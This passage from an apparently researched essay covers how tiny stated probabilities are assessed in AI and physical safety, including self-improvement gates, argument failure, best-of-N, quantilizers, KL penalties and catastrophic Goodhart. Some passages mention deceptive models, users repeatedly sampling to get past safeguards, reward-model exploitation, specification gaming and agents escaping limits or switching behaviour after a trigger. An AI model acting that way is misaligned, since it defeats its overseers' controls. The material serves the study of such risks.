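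Some designers accept a weaker guarantee in return for faster progress. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of accepted updates that cause an unacceptable loss, instead of the chance of ever accepting one. In tests on question answering and programming, when a gate accepted every update with a higher test score, an average of 45.59% of the accepted updates made the agent worse. Their gate reduced this to 2.78%, and the agents also ended with higher scores than under stricter statistical gates. This is a good trade if a bad update lowers performance by a fraction of a percentage point and a later update can make up for it. If one bad update could be catastrophic, 2.78% is billions of times too high for a system that will adopt a billion updates.

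Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that gates which classify modifications as safe or unsafe can't meet strict limits on accepting unsafe ones and remain useful. Safe and unsafe modifications often look alike, so a gate that rejects nearly all the unsafe ones also rejects nearly all the safe ones. Suppose safe modifications score one standard deviation higher on average than unsafe ones, and the gate may accept an unsafe one with a probability of at most 10^-6. It can then accept about 87 safe modifications in a million, compared with about 500,000 for a gate that proves safety. At a limit of 10^-1000, it would accept a safe modification with a probability of about 10^-971.

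These figures depend heavily on how different the two groups look. With a gap of five standard deviations, the classifier could accept about 600,000 in a million at the 10^-6 limit, but Scrivens reports gaps of less than a tenth of a standard deviation in three systems. The alternative is a gate that accepts a change only if it stays close enough to a known safe setting for a mathematical bound to show that it is harmless. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, such a gate accepted 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones. The absence of unsafe changes depended on an estimate of how sharply the model's behaviour responds to changes, and Scrivens could prove the necessary bound only for changes to at most 17,408 parameters.

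*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. The proof constructs a modification that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. The result also holds for gates that use random numbers, even if they are allowed to err a third of the time. No such gate can therefore guarantee an error rate of 10^-6 both for accepting bad modifications and for rejecting good ones.

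A gate can still be safe by rejecting many good changes. For example, a gate that rejects every change never accepts a bad one. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can identify improvements perfectly if it judges them by a test with a time limit and considers a fixed number of proposals. But they construct a series of updates in which every step raises the score on the time-limited test while the agent's true performance falls.

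## What remains when the argument itself may be wrong

An engineer who calculates a failure probability of 10^-1000 may have slipped in the arithmetic, missed a cause or made a wrong assumption about physics, and any of these mistakes is far more likely than 10^-1000. Argument failure occurs when the theory, model or calculation behind a stated probability is wrong. To turn a stated probability into a credence, we have to add the risk that remains if the argument fails.

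### The formula

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to do this. Let X be the outcome and A the claim that the argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the outcome if the argument is sound. The reader wants P(X), the probability of the outcome all things considered, and the two are related by a basic rule of probability:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

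Suppose that one in a thousand arguments of this quality fails, and that if this one fails, the outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The last term is then 10^-3 × 10^-3, or 10^-6, regardless of the probability given in the report.

| Stated probability | Credence | Share due to argument failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 10^-3 | 0.1% |
| 10^-6 | 2 × 10^-6 | 50% |
| 10^-9 | 1.001 × 10^-6 | 99.9% |
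| 10^-1000 | 10^-6 | practically all |
| 0 ("impossible") | 10^-6 | all |

A developer who lowers the stated probability from 10^-6 to 10^-1000 only halves the credence. In the units used earlier, the new stated probability is 3,322 bits of improbability, but the credence is only about 20. For a stated probability of 10^-3, argument failure makes almost no difference, which is why people can usually ignore it when they discuss ordinary risks.

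Allowing for a mistake in an argument can noticeably raise a tiny probability but not noticeably lower it, because there is almost no room below it. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a mistake could just as easily have made the stated probability too high, but correcting 10^-1000 to 10^-2000 would not noticeably change anyone's credence.

The paper also applies the formula to its own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and that readers should take reports at face value. A reader of a report that gives 10^-9 should then have a credence of 0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6, or about 10^-7. Even this much doubt lowers the formula's answer of 10^-6 by only a factor of ten, and the result is still a hundred times the reported figure.

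### How often arguments fail

The formula needs two numbers that nobody can measure directly. To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues look at retractions of published articles. In a large database of biomedical research, the raw retraction rate was 6.3 × 10^-5. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 0.001 and 0.01 if every journal's articles received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Most retractions between 1982 and 2002 were due to honest errors rather than misconduct. Many flawed articles are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

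To estimate the rate for a particular argument, Ord and colleagues split it into three parts. The theory is the general background, such as Newton's laws. The model applies the theory to the case at hand, for example by deciding which planets matter for an asteroid's path. The calculation works out the result. To get the probability that the whole argument is sound, they multiply the probabilities that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate if the theory is, and that the calculation is correct.

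Calculations go wrong surprisingly often, even when lives depend on them. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. Risk analysts probably do better, and Ord and colleagues think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for them. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

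The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 is an example of model failure. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An example of theory failure is the physicist Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. He calculated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. He could not have included the heat from radioactive decay, because nobody had discovered it yet. The modern figure is more than a hundred times higher.

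Many common mistakes would hardly affect a claim of 10^-1000. If a copying error made the figure a million times too low, the right answer would be 10^-994. In the earlier memory cell example, an energy barrier 10% lower than the designer thought would change 10^-1000 to 10^-900. The mistakes that matter leave out a way the outcome could happen, such as cosmic rays in the memory cell or the stolen password that switches off ten safeguards. Error rates for dosing and rounding are therefore weak evidence of how often an extreme claim is badly wrong. Castle Bravo and Kelvin are closer parallels, but nobody has counted how often such omissions occur.

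### The colliders

Particle colliders are the best-known case in which scientists had to argue that an experiment would not destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in the United States in 2000, some people worried that it might create strangelets. These hypothetical clumps of matter could turn the atomic nuclei they touch into more strangelets, until they had converted the whole planet.

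Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the Moon and stars have survived. One analysis used this argument to put the risk below 2 × 10^-9 per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had a 10^-4 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

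The argument turned out to have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When they corrected for this, they arrived at a limit of 10^-12 a year, which is even lower than the original. Correcting the flaw did not reveal a greater danger, but the experts who had approved the collider could not have known that it wouldn't.

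*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* finds a different mistake in another safety report on the RHIC. If the collider were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays should have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The chance that the Moon would have survived is then about e^-10,000, or 10^-4343, so we can safely reject that hypothesis. But if the collider had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, we would expect only one dangerous strangelet on the report's most cautious assumptions, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore hardly any evidence against a risk of 10^-4, which the physicists had called "a comfortable margin of error". Their tiny probability was correct, but it ruled out only a near-certain catastrophe.

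The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a safety analysis that found no significant risk but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford. The paper objects that such a number is not robust, because the estimate is much more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

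The written analysis has a better defence against error than a small number, because it consists of three arguments that back each other up.

1. Several physical theories imply that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once.
2. If black holes did not evaporate, they would probably also keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then already have produced charged black holes that got stuck in the Earth, and the Earth has survived.
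3. If black holes were both stable and neutral, any kind that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If each of the three arguments had an independent 1% chance of failing, the probability that all three fail would be 10^-6. A common cause, such as an error in a theory that all three rely on, would make that probability higher.

Ord and colleagues assume that the destruction of the Earth would be at least as bad as the deaths of the 6.5 billion people alive at the time. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives for the sake of the experiment, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 × 10^-7. If the safety argument has a 10^-4 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster given that it is wrong must be below 0.15%. They consider it overly bold to assume this without further argument, and conclude that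 the safety report should not be the final word.

The LHC has since run for years without causing a disaster. This doesn't settle the dispute, because even Ord and colleagues' illustrative numbers imply that disaster was extremely unlikely. The dispute is mainly about how likely a disaster would be if the safety argument were wrong. A physicist could reply that a flaw in the argument wouldn't create a dangerous black hole. The black hole would still have to form, survive and grow, and 0.15% may be far too high a probability for all of that. But this reply is also an argument that could be wrong.

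### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The essayist Scott Alexander describes the same gap as the difference between confidence inside an argument and confidence outside it. An election model might give the incumbent a billion-to-one chance of winning, which is the confidence inside the argument. The confidence outside it should also reflect that political scientists build bad models much more often than once in a billion attempts.

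In one account, an investment bank's analysts calculated that their trading strategy had a one in 10^135 chance of missing its targets in a given year. The financial crisis began the next year, and the strategy failed. The analysts' model had left out the possibility of such a crisis, so nobody should conclude from the failure that an event of probability 10^-135 had occurred.

People are also overconfident when they don't use a model. Alexander cites experiments in which people answered true-or-false trivia questions and estimated the chance that they were wrong. Those who claimed to be 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time. Those who put their chance of error at one in a million were wrong about 5% of the time, or 50,000 times as often as they claimed. These experiments tested unaided judgement, so the figures may not apply to a calculation that several people have checked.

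In 2015 Alexander used these results to challenge readers who thought the chance of dangerous superintelligent AI within a century was below one in a million. He asked them to imagine making a million equally difficult predictions about technology and getting only one wrong. At 25 predictions per page, the list would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace*.

He also suggested looking for separate routes to the outcome, which is a more useful check. Suppose there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering will produce people far more intelligent than anyone alive, and a 1% chance that they would then build such an AI. This route alone has a probability of one in 10,000. Anyone who puts the outcome at one in a million has to believe that every route, including this one, is less likely than that, and most people who give such a figure have never considered the routes individually.

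### When a tiny credence is justified

These considerations don't justify a minimum for all credences, such as 10^-6, because such a minimum would contradict the rules of probability. In a lottery with a billion tickets and one winner, the chances of all the tickets must add up to 1. If each ticket had a chance of at least 10^-6, they would add up to at least 1,000.

The formula doesn't imply a floor either. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that our model of the lottery is wrong, perhaps because somebody rigged the draw. If we know nothing that connects the rigging to a particular ticket, that ticket still has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning a rigged draw, so both terms of the formula use the same probability and the credence stays at 10^-9. But if the ticket belongs to the organiser's brother, it might have a 10% chance of winning a rigged draw, and the credence rises to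 about 10^-4.

The same reasoning applies to the 3,322 coins. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody has replaced them all with two-headed coins, our credence in 3,322 heads should be at least 10^-9. But that possibility doesn't make a typical mixed sequence more likely, and our credence in most sequences must be about 10^-1000 or less, since there are about 10^1000 of them. If someone writes down one of the mixed sequences before the tosses, our credence in it should rise too, because a cheat might rig the tosses to match it.

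If an error in the argument would make the outcome likely, the credence in that outcome can't be much lower than the chance of such an error. Otherwise, a tiny stated probability can still be reasonable despite serious doubts about the model.

With mathematical statements, an error does favour the outcome, since a faulty check might well hide the fact that a number isn't prime. Yudkowsky once argued that nobody could be 99.99% sure that 53 is prime, because a person who made 10,000 separate statements of this kind would get more than one wrong. He was alluding to an anecdote that de Blanc (2008) retells in *Infinite Certainty*. A friend agreed to pay de Blanc $100 if 7 turned out not to be prime, then accepted the same bet on 11, 13 and other numbers. The friend turned down 27 and 33 but accepted 51, which is 3 × 17.

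A critic of Yudkowsky's argument replied that the friend lost through carelessness. Any number below 64 that isn't prime can be divided by 2, 3, 5 or 7. None of these divides 53, and anyone can check this several times. Someone who does can be far more than 99.99% sure that 53 is prime, even if they would get tired and make a mistake before they had checked 10,000 other numbers. Repeated checks justify the tiny credence that it isn't prime because they make an error very unlikely.

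To check whether a 200-digit number is prime, mathematicians rely on a program that applies a random test. In the standard version, a number that isn't prime passes each round with a probability of at most 1/4. The stated probability that such a number passes every round is therefore below 10^-50 for 84 rounds and below 10^-1000 for 1,661 rounds. Cook (2010), in *probability a number is prime*, asks whether an error probability of less than 10^-50 is really believable. It isn't believable as a credence, because a bug in the program could let the same non-prime number pass every round. Running 1,661 rounds instead of 84 gives no protection against that bug.

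Many AI safety claims are more like the example of 3,322 heads than the lottery ticket example. In the earlier comparison of a harmless model with a deceptive one, the probability of 10^-1000 applied only to the harmless model. A deceptive model might cause a catastrophe on purpose, so the credence in a catastrophe can't be much lower than the chance that the developer has misjudged the model.

People can also misuse the possibility of error. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that writers sometimes manufacture non-trivial probabilities for poorly supported claims. For example, someone might describe a strange catastrophe, point out that no argument against it is more than 99.9% reliable, and conclude that its probability is at least 0.1%. This confuses the chance that the argument is wrong with the chance that the catastrophe happens. The inference would be valid only if the catastrophe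 were certain whenever the argument was wrong. The same reasoning could also assign 0.1% to each of 2,000 mutually exclusive catastrophes, which would add up to 200%, although their total probability cannot exceed 100%.

Ord and colleagues answer critics who say that their formula would forbid even dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping one won't destroy the world. But without a plausible way for this to happen, not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the risks cancel out. A safety reviewer who rejects a stated probability of 10^-1000 should therefore describe a specific mistake in the argument and explain how it would make the outcome more likely.

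### How people state tiny risks

Anyone using the formula has to put a number, such as "one in a thousand", on the chance that an argument is wrong. Experiments suggest that such estimates can depend enormously on how the question is asked.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks in 2022. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events, gave 0.38%. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, report an interview with the institute's research director about what it found when it also surveyed several hundred members of the public.

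At first the public's answers fell between those of the two groups, with a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. The researchers then asked the same people again, this time giving them eight or ten examples of rare events and their actual probabilities. The medians fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for any cause, decreases by factors of 600,000 and 750,000.

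These people had learned nothing new about AI. Karger suspects that people who say "2%" often don't distinguish it from one in 300,000. But the lower figures may be no more accurate. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. They may have been trying to say "very unlikely" in whatever terms the survey offered. The new question also used odds instead of percentages, so the format could explain part of the drop.

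Nobody had tried this on the experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on these groups, because the experts had already formed views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. If the answers fell by a factor of 1,000 instead of nearly a million, the superforecasters' estimate would drop from 0.38% to about four in a million.

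Simpler changes also affect what people say. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) asked people about the chances of various health events. Some typed a number, some marked a line from 0% to 100%, and some used a line with a magnifier that appeared when they clicked on it. People who used either line gave fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, especially if they were less comfortable with numbers. This helps to distinguish 1% from zero, but no ordinary line can show the difference between 10^-6 and 10^-1000, because on a line 10 centimetres long, even 10^-6 is only a ten-thousandth of a millimetre from the end.

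Researchers can test which formats for eliciting small probabilities work best by asking about risks whose frequency is known, such as death by lightning. Karger said early results from such a study showed that some formats produce more accurate answers. Until there is more evidence, an engineer who needs the probability that an argument fails should start with a count of how often similar arguments have failed, if one exists. Without such a count, a credence of 10^-6 that comes from multiplying two guesses of "one in a thousand" could easily be wrong by several powers of ten.

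### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

A machine-checked proof is a proof whose every step a computer has verified against fixed rules of logic. This removes almost all errors of calculation, and a small program that only checks such steps is easier to trust than a person reading hundreds of pages. The remaining risks are faulty hardware and bugs in the checker.

A proof doesn't show that the theory and the model behind a safety claim fit the world. Suppose that the theory, the model and the calculation each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is about 0.3%. A perfect proof rules out only errors in the calculation, so it reduces this chance by only a third, to about 0.2%.

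A bug in Java, a widely used programming language, shows how a model can fail in this way. To search a sorted list, a program repeatedly looks at the middle item, and Java's standard code found the middle by adding two positions and halving the sum. A proof about ordinary whole numbers would have confirmed that this method is correct. But the computer stores positions in a format with a maximum value, and in very large lists the sum could exceed it. The bug went unnoticed for nine years, though a proof that modelled the computer's actual number format would have exposed it.

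A machine-checked proof would not have helped at Castle Bravo, because the designers had left a reaction out of their model. Such a proof would also not help with the chemical reactor described earlier if its model leaves out corrosion.

The specification can also be wrong. If a developer proves that an AI will never send a message containing instructions for a weapon, but defines "instructions" as a list of forbidden phrases, the AI could satisfy the theorem and still give the instructions in other words. To write a formal proof, however, developers must at least state every assumption and definition they use. Reviewers can then check these one by one, which is much harder when an argument in ordinary language leaves some of them unstated.

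### What a stated 10^-1000 is still good for

If a developer states a probability of failure of 10^-1000 and the calculation follows from its assumptions, nearly all the remaining risk is that the assumptions are wrong. If the stated probability is 10^-6, some of the risk comes from failures already included in the calculation, which made up half the risk in the example at the start.

This matters when the outcome has many chances to occur. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the safety argument for the service handling 12 billion requests a week is wrong, and that one request in a thousand fails if it is. The credence that a given request will fail is then about 10^-6, whether the argument states a probability of 10^-6 or 10^-1000 per request. But if the stated probability is 10^-6, there will almost certainly be thousands of failures every week even if the argument is sound.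 If it is 10^-1000, there is a 99.9% chance that the service never fails and a 0.1% chance that it fails 12 million times a week.

Testing can also help with the second service, although no test can confirm 10^-1000. If the argument were wrong, the probability of 10,000 requests without a failure would be only about 4.5 × 10^-5. After such a test, the chance that the argument is wrong in this way falls from 10^-3 to about 4.5 × 10^-8, and the credence that the next request will fail falls to about 4.5 × 10^-11. For the service with a stated 10^-6, the same test leaves the credence at about 10^-6, because failures would occur at that rate even if the argument were sound.

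The test catches only mistakes that cause failures during testing. A model that behaves differently in 2032, or an attacker who steals the password after launch, would cause no failures in those 10,000 requests. For such mistakes, Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculation independently, and that a separate "red team" try to prove the safety argument wrong. If the stated probability is 10^-1000, the red team can spend all its time on the assumptions instead of disputing the size of that number.

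## How search and training make rare outcomes common

Every stated probability assumes some way of producing outcomes. Suppose a computer types characters at random, choosing each from the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard. The chance that it types a specific working program of 506 characters is slightly below 10^-1000, but a programmer who needs that program can write it in a few minutes. People who write code draw from a different distribution, in which working programs are common.

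If a developer calculates that a model gives some answer with a probability of 10^-1000, the figure holds only for that model and that way of choosing answers. Further training changes the model, and a user who searches for the answer changes the way of choosing. A system's base distribution is its behaviour before any such change.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses this gap to measure how strongly a process optimises. He ranks the possible outcomes by how much the process favours them, finds the probability that a random choice would do at least as well as the actual result, and converts that probability to bits. The 506-character program would score less than 3,322 bits, the score for an outcome with probability 10^-1000, because the measure also counts the many other texts that would do the same job.

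### Picking the best of N

The simplest form of selection, called best-of-N sampling, is to draw N samples from the base distribution and keep the one with the highest score. Developers use it to improve a chatbot's answers. The scores often come from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

Suppose the top-scoring output has a base probability of p. Best-of-N returns it if it appears at least once among the N samples, so the earlier formula for at least one failure applies. With a million samples, the chance of returning it is 63% for p = 10^-6 but 10^-994 for p = 10^-1000.

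*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also derives the probability of every other output. Let F be the chance that one sample scores no higher than a given output, and G the chance that it scores lower. If no two outputs have the same score, best-of-N returns the given output when all N samples score no higher and at least one sample is that output. The probability of this is F^N − G^N. The output's base probability is F − G, so best-of-N makes it at most N times as likely.

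Each doubling of N therefore removes at most one bit of improbability. A million samples remove about 20 bits. An outcome with probability 10^-1000 has about 3,322 bits, and the 10^141 imaginary requests described earlier would remove only about 468 of them, so no blind search can find an outcome that rare.

A hostile user can also ask for a forbidden answer many times and keep the best reply. Beirami and colleagues cite work in which researchers used this method, known as best-of-N, to get around a model's safeguards.

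### Search that improves in steps

Blind search is hopeless for an outcome with probability 10^-1000 because it starts over with every sample. For example, 3,322 fair coins tossed together all land heads with about that probability. But someone who keeps the coins that land heads and tosses only the others again will get all heads after an average of about 13 rounds and 6,600 tosses.

This works because each round reveals which coins are already right, and the advantage disappears without that feedback. Suppose a lock has a random 3,322-bit key. If the lock displays how many bits of each guess are right, a guesser can change one bit at a time and find the key in about 3,300 guesses. If the lock only opens or stays shut, no method beats blind guessing. Programming is more like the first lock, since error messages and failed tests show programmers what to change.

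To judge whether a search could reach a rare outcome, we need to know whether partial progress raises the score. Neural networks often provide this feedback through their gradients. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used gradients to search for strings of 133 tokens that a reward model would score highly. After 1,000 rounds of improvement, the best string had a probability of about 10^-582 under the chatbot Llama 2-chat. This figure is for the exact string, and the chance of getting some string with an equally high score may be much higher.

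A hostile user can direct a search in the same way if the system reveals how close each attempt came. Developers can make this harder by hiding internal scores and giving the same refusal to near misses as to hopeless attempts. But if partly harmful answers get through, users can still build on them.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the "quantilizer" as a way to limit how far selection can go. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as a compromise between imitating a person and maximising a goal.

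1. Start with a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and summed over outcomes.
3. Keep the best fraction q of the distribution.
4. Choose at random from what remains, in proportion to the base probabilities.

An action that is kept becomes at most 1/q times as probable as before, and the rest get probability zero. Expected harm is the sum of each action's harm multiplied by its probability, so it also rises by a factor of at most 1/q. With q = 10^-3, an outcome with a base probability of 10^-6 can reach at most 10^-3, and one with a base probability of 10^-1000 can reach at most 10^-997.

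Taylor also proved that no other method does better under the same limit on expected harm. Suppose the designers know that the base distribution has low expected harm, but not which actions are harmful. An agent that makes any action more than 1/q times as probable could exceed the limit, because all the harm might come from that action. The best it can do is multiply the probabilities of the most useful actions by 1/q until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer does. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, a post about quantilizers, considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, and notes that best-of-N is simpler and works almost as well.

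A quantilizer's guarantee is only as good as its base distribution. If the top-scoring thousandth of base actions is catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 10^-3 will choose a catastrophic action every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a good base distribution to a large heap of apples with a single rotten one, but asks where anyone would get a distribution they could trust that much. Designers would also be tempted to lower q, because this seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

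A quantilizer may be unsafe even if its base distribution is safe on average. Suppose the utility function ignores 1,000 units of harm from each of half of all ordinary actions, and 1,001 units of good from each of the other half. The average is slightly positive, but a quantilizer with q = 1/2 might keep only the harmful half. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that quantilizers have a useful guarantee when such hidden benefits have an upper limit. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

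The limit can also fail when an agent makes repeated decisions. Suppose an agent buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution is a fair coin toss. With q = 1/2, it can raise the probability of either choice from 50% to 100%. Over 3,322 minutes, it can therefore produce any sequence of trades it chooses, although each sequence had a base probability of about 10^-1000. This would matter if, for example, another computer ran the record of trades as a program. A designer can avoid the problem by quantilizing over whole sequences, which at most doubles the probability of any sequence, but then the agent has to evaluate complete plans instead of single trades.

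An agent might also escape its limits by building a maximiser to do its work. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if building a maximiser is a bizarre action under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the quantilizing method when it improves itself or builds a successor.

Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. In each, the score given to the agent differed from what the designer wanted. The robot got points for leaning forward, for instance, so an agent trained to maximise its score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers outperformed the maximisers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The quantilizers learned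 from 380 to 3,835 human demonstrations per task, too few to show what happens to actions with a base probability of 10^-6.

### The KL cost of a rare outcome

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and an algorithm makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. To stop the model from changing too much, they often subtract from the reward a penalty based on the model's KL divergence from the base model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here, it is the natural logarithm of an output's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the new model's outputs. It is measured in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

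The cheapest way to raise an outcome's probability from b to a is to scale up everything that includes the outcome by one factor and scale down everything else by another. The cost in nats is

a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

| New probability | Cost from 10^-6 | Cost from 10^-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 nats | 2.3 nats |
| 1% | 0.08 nats | 23 nats |
| 50% | 6.2 nats | 1,151 nats |
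| Near certainty | 13.8 nats | 2,303 nats |

An outcome with probability 10^-1000 is 10^994 times rarer than one with probability 10^-6, but raising its probability takes only a few hundred times as many nats, because the number needed depends on the logarithm of the starting probability. Making a very rare outcome happen occasionally also takes few nats. With 10 nats, an agent could raise an outcome's probability from 10^-6 to about 76%, or from 10^-1000 to about 0.4%.

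A quantilizer protects much better against the rarer outcome. With q = 10^-3, its KL divergence from the base is 6.9 nats, and it can raise a probability of 10^-1000 to at most 10^-997. Another agent with the same KL divergence could raise it to 0.3%, because a KL limit applies only to an average and lets an agent use all the allowed divergence on one outcome. A quantilizer limits the increase for every action separately.

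If the reward is bounded, a KL penalty can also limit how much more likely any output becomes. Beirami and colleagues give the formula for the best trade-off between reward and penalty, in which each output's new probability is proportional to its old one multiplied by e^(r/β). Here r is the output's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no output can become more than e^10, or about 22,026, times as likely. An outcome with probability 10^-6 could then reach about 2.2%, and one with probability 10^-1000 only about 2 × 10^-996. This limit holds for the mathematical optimum, which actual training may not reach.

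### Catastrophic Goodhart

Many reward functions have no upper limit, and all are somewhat wrong. Kwa and colleagues write the reward as V + X, where V is how useful an output really is and X is the error. They ask whether a KL penalty ensures that training to increase V + X also increases V.

The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and a light tail otherwise. The table below compares a heavy tail, where the chance of a reward above t is 1/t^2, with a light tail, where it is e^-t. In each row, an agent makes rewards above t just common enough to raise its average reward by at least about 10.

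| Reward above | New probability | Cost with a heavy tail | Cost with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10 nats |

When rewards have a heavy tail, an agent can get the same gain in average reward with less and less KL divergence by seeking out rarer and larger rewards. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high average and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They extend the proof to language models, showing that if X has a heavy tail and V has a light one, a model can earn an enormous average reward under a severe KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

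Kwa and colleagues found the same problem with another method of selection, which keeps only outputs with a reward above some threshold. If the error is independent of usefulness and has a much heavier tail than usefulness does, raising the threshold eventually selects only for error, and average usefulness returns to its starting level. Average usefulness instead keeps growing if the error is independent and has a sufficiently light tail, and usefulness has no upper limit.

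In practice, error and usefulness are probably not independent. In one of their examples, errors average out to zero at every level of usefulness, but they are large for mediocre answers and absent for very good and very bad ones. Selecting for high reward then picks mediocre answers, even though the errors have a light tail.

To see which case applies to real reward models, they scored 30,000 random strings with each of two open models and 16,000 chatbot answers with one of them. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. An agent would also gain little from the string of probability 10^-582 that their search found. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13.35 nats from the agent's original behaviour. With the same divergence, the agent could gain far more by favouring ordinary answers with high scores.

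These tests are encouraging but limited, because 30,000 samples will usually miss anything much rarer than 10^-4, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings. Kwa and colleagues don't expect training to lead naturally to a model with both a huge reward and almost no KL divergence. Developers can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward, but a cap can cause other problems. For example, if a trading agent's reward stops falling beyond a certain loss, the agent has no reason to avoid larger losses.

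### When the base model is an imitation

A KL penalty keeps a model close to its base model, but a chatbot's base model only imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why an agent close to the imitator may still be far from the people. Suppose people never press a certain button, but the imitator presses it one time in a million because its data can't rule this out. If an agent presses it 1% of the time, its KL divergence is only 0.08 nats from the imitator but infinite from the people.

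Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that treats every possible computer program as a theory of how people act. It starts from the kind of prior described earlier, in which a program's probability halves with each extra bit of length, and updates by Bayes' rule. The proof works roughly as follows.

1. Take any program that predicts people well. Write an altered version that predicts the same behaviour until some event happens for the first time, and then predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
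2. If the event has never happened, both programs fit the data equally well, so no evidence so far can favour the original.
3. The altered program is longer, because it must recognise the event and search for a good plan. If this takes L extra bits, its probability is still at least 2^-L times that of the original.
4. An agent that waits for the event and then follows the plan therefore has a KL divergence of at most about L bits from the imitator.

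If the extra code fits into 3,322 bits, the imitator must assign this switch in behaviour a probability of at least about 10^-1000, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way. Making the switch certain then requires a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 2,303 nats. With 20 bits of extra code, it would require at most about 14 nats.

Training the imitator on more data hardly helps. The limit depends on how simple the new event is, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

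KL divergence adds up over everything a model writes, so even a budget of 2,303 nats can run out. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, a model would use it up in about 230,000 tokens. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total instead of the average per token.

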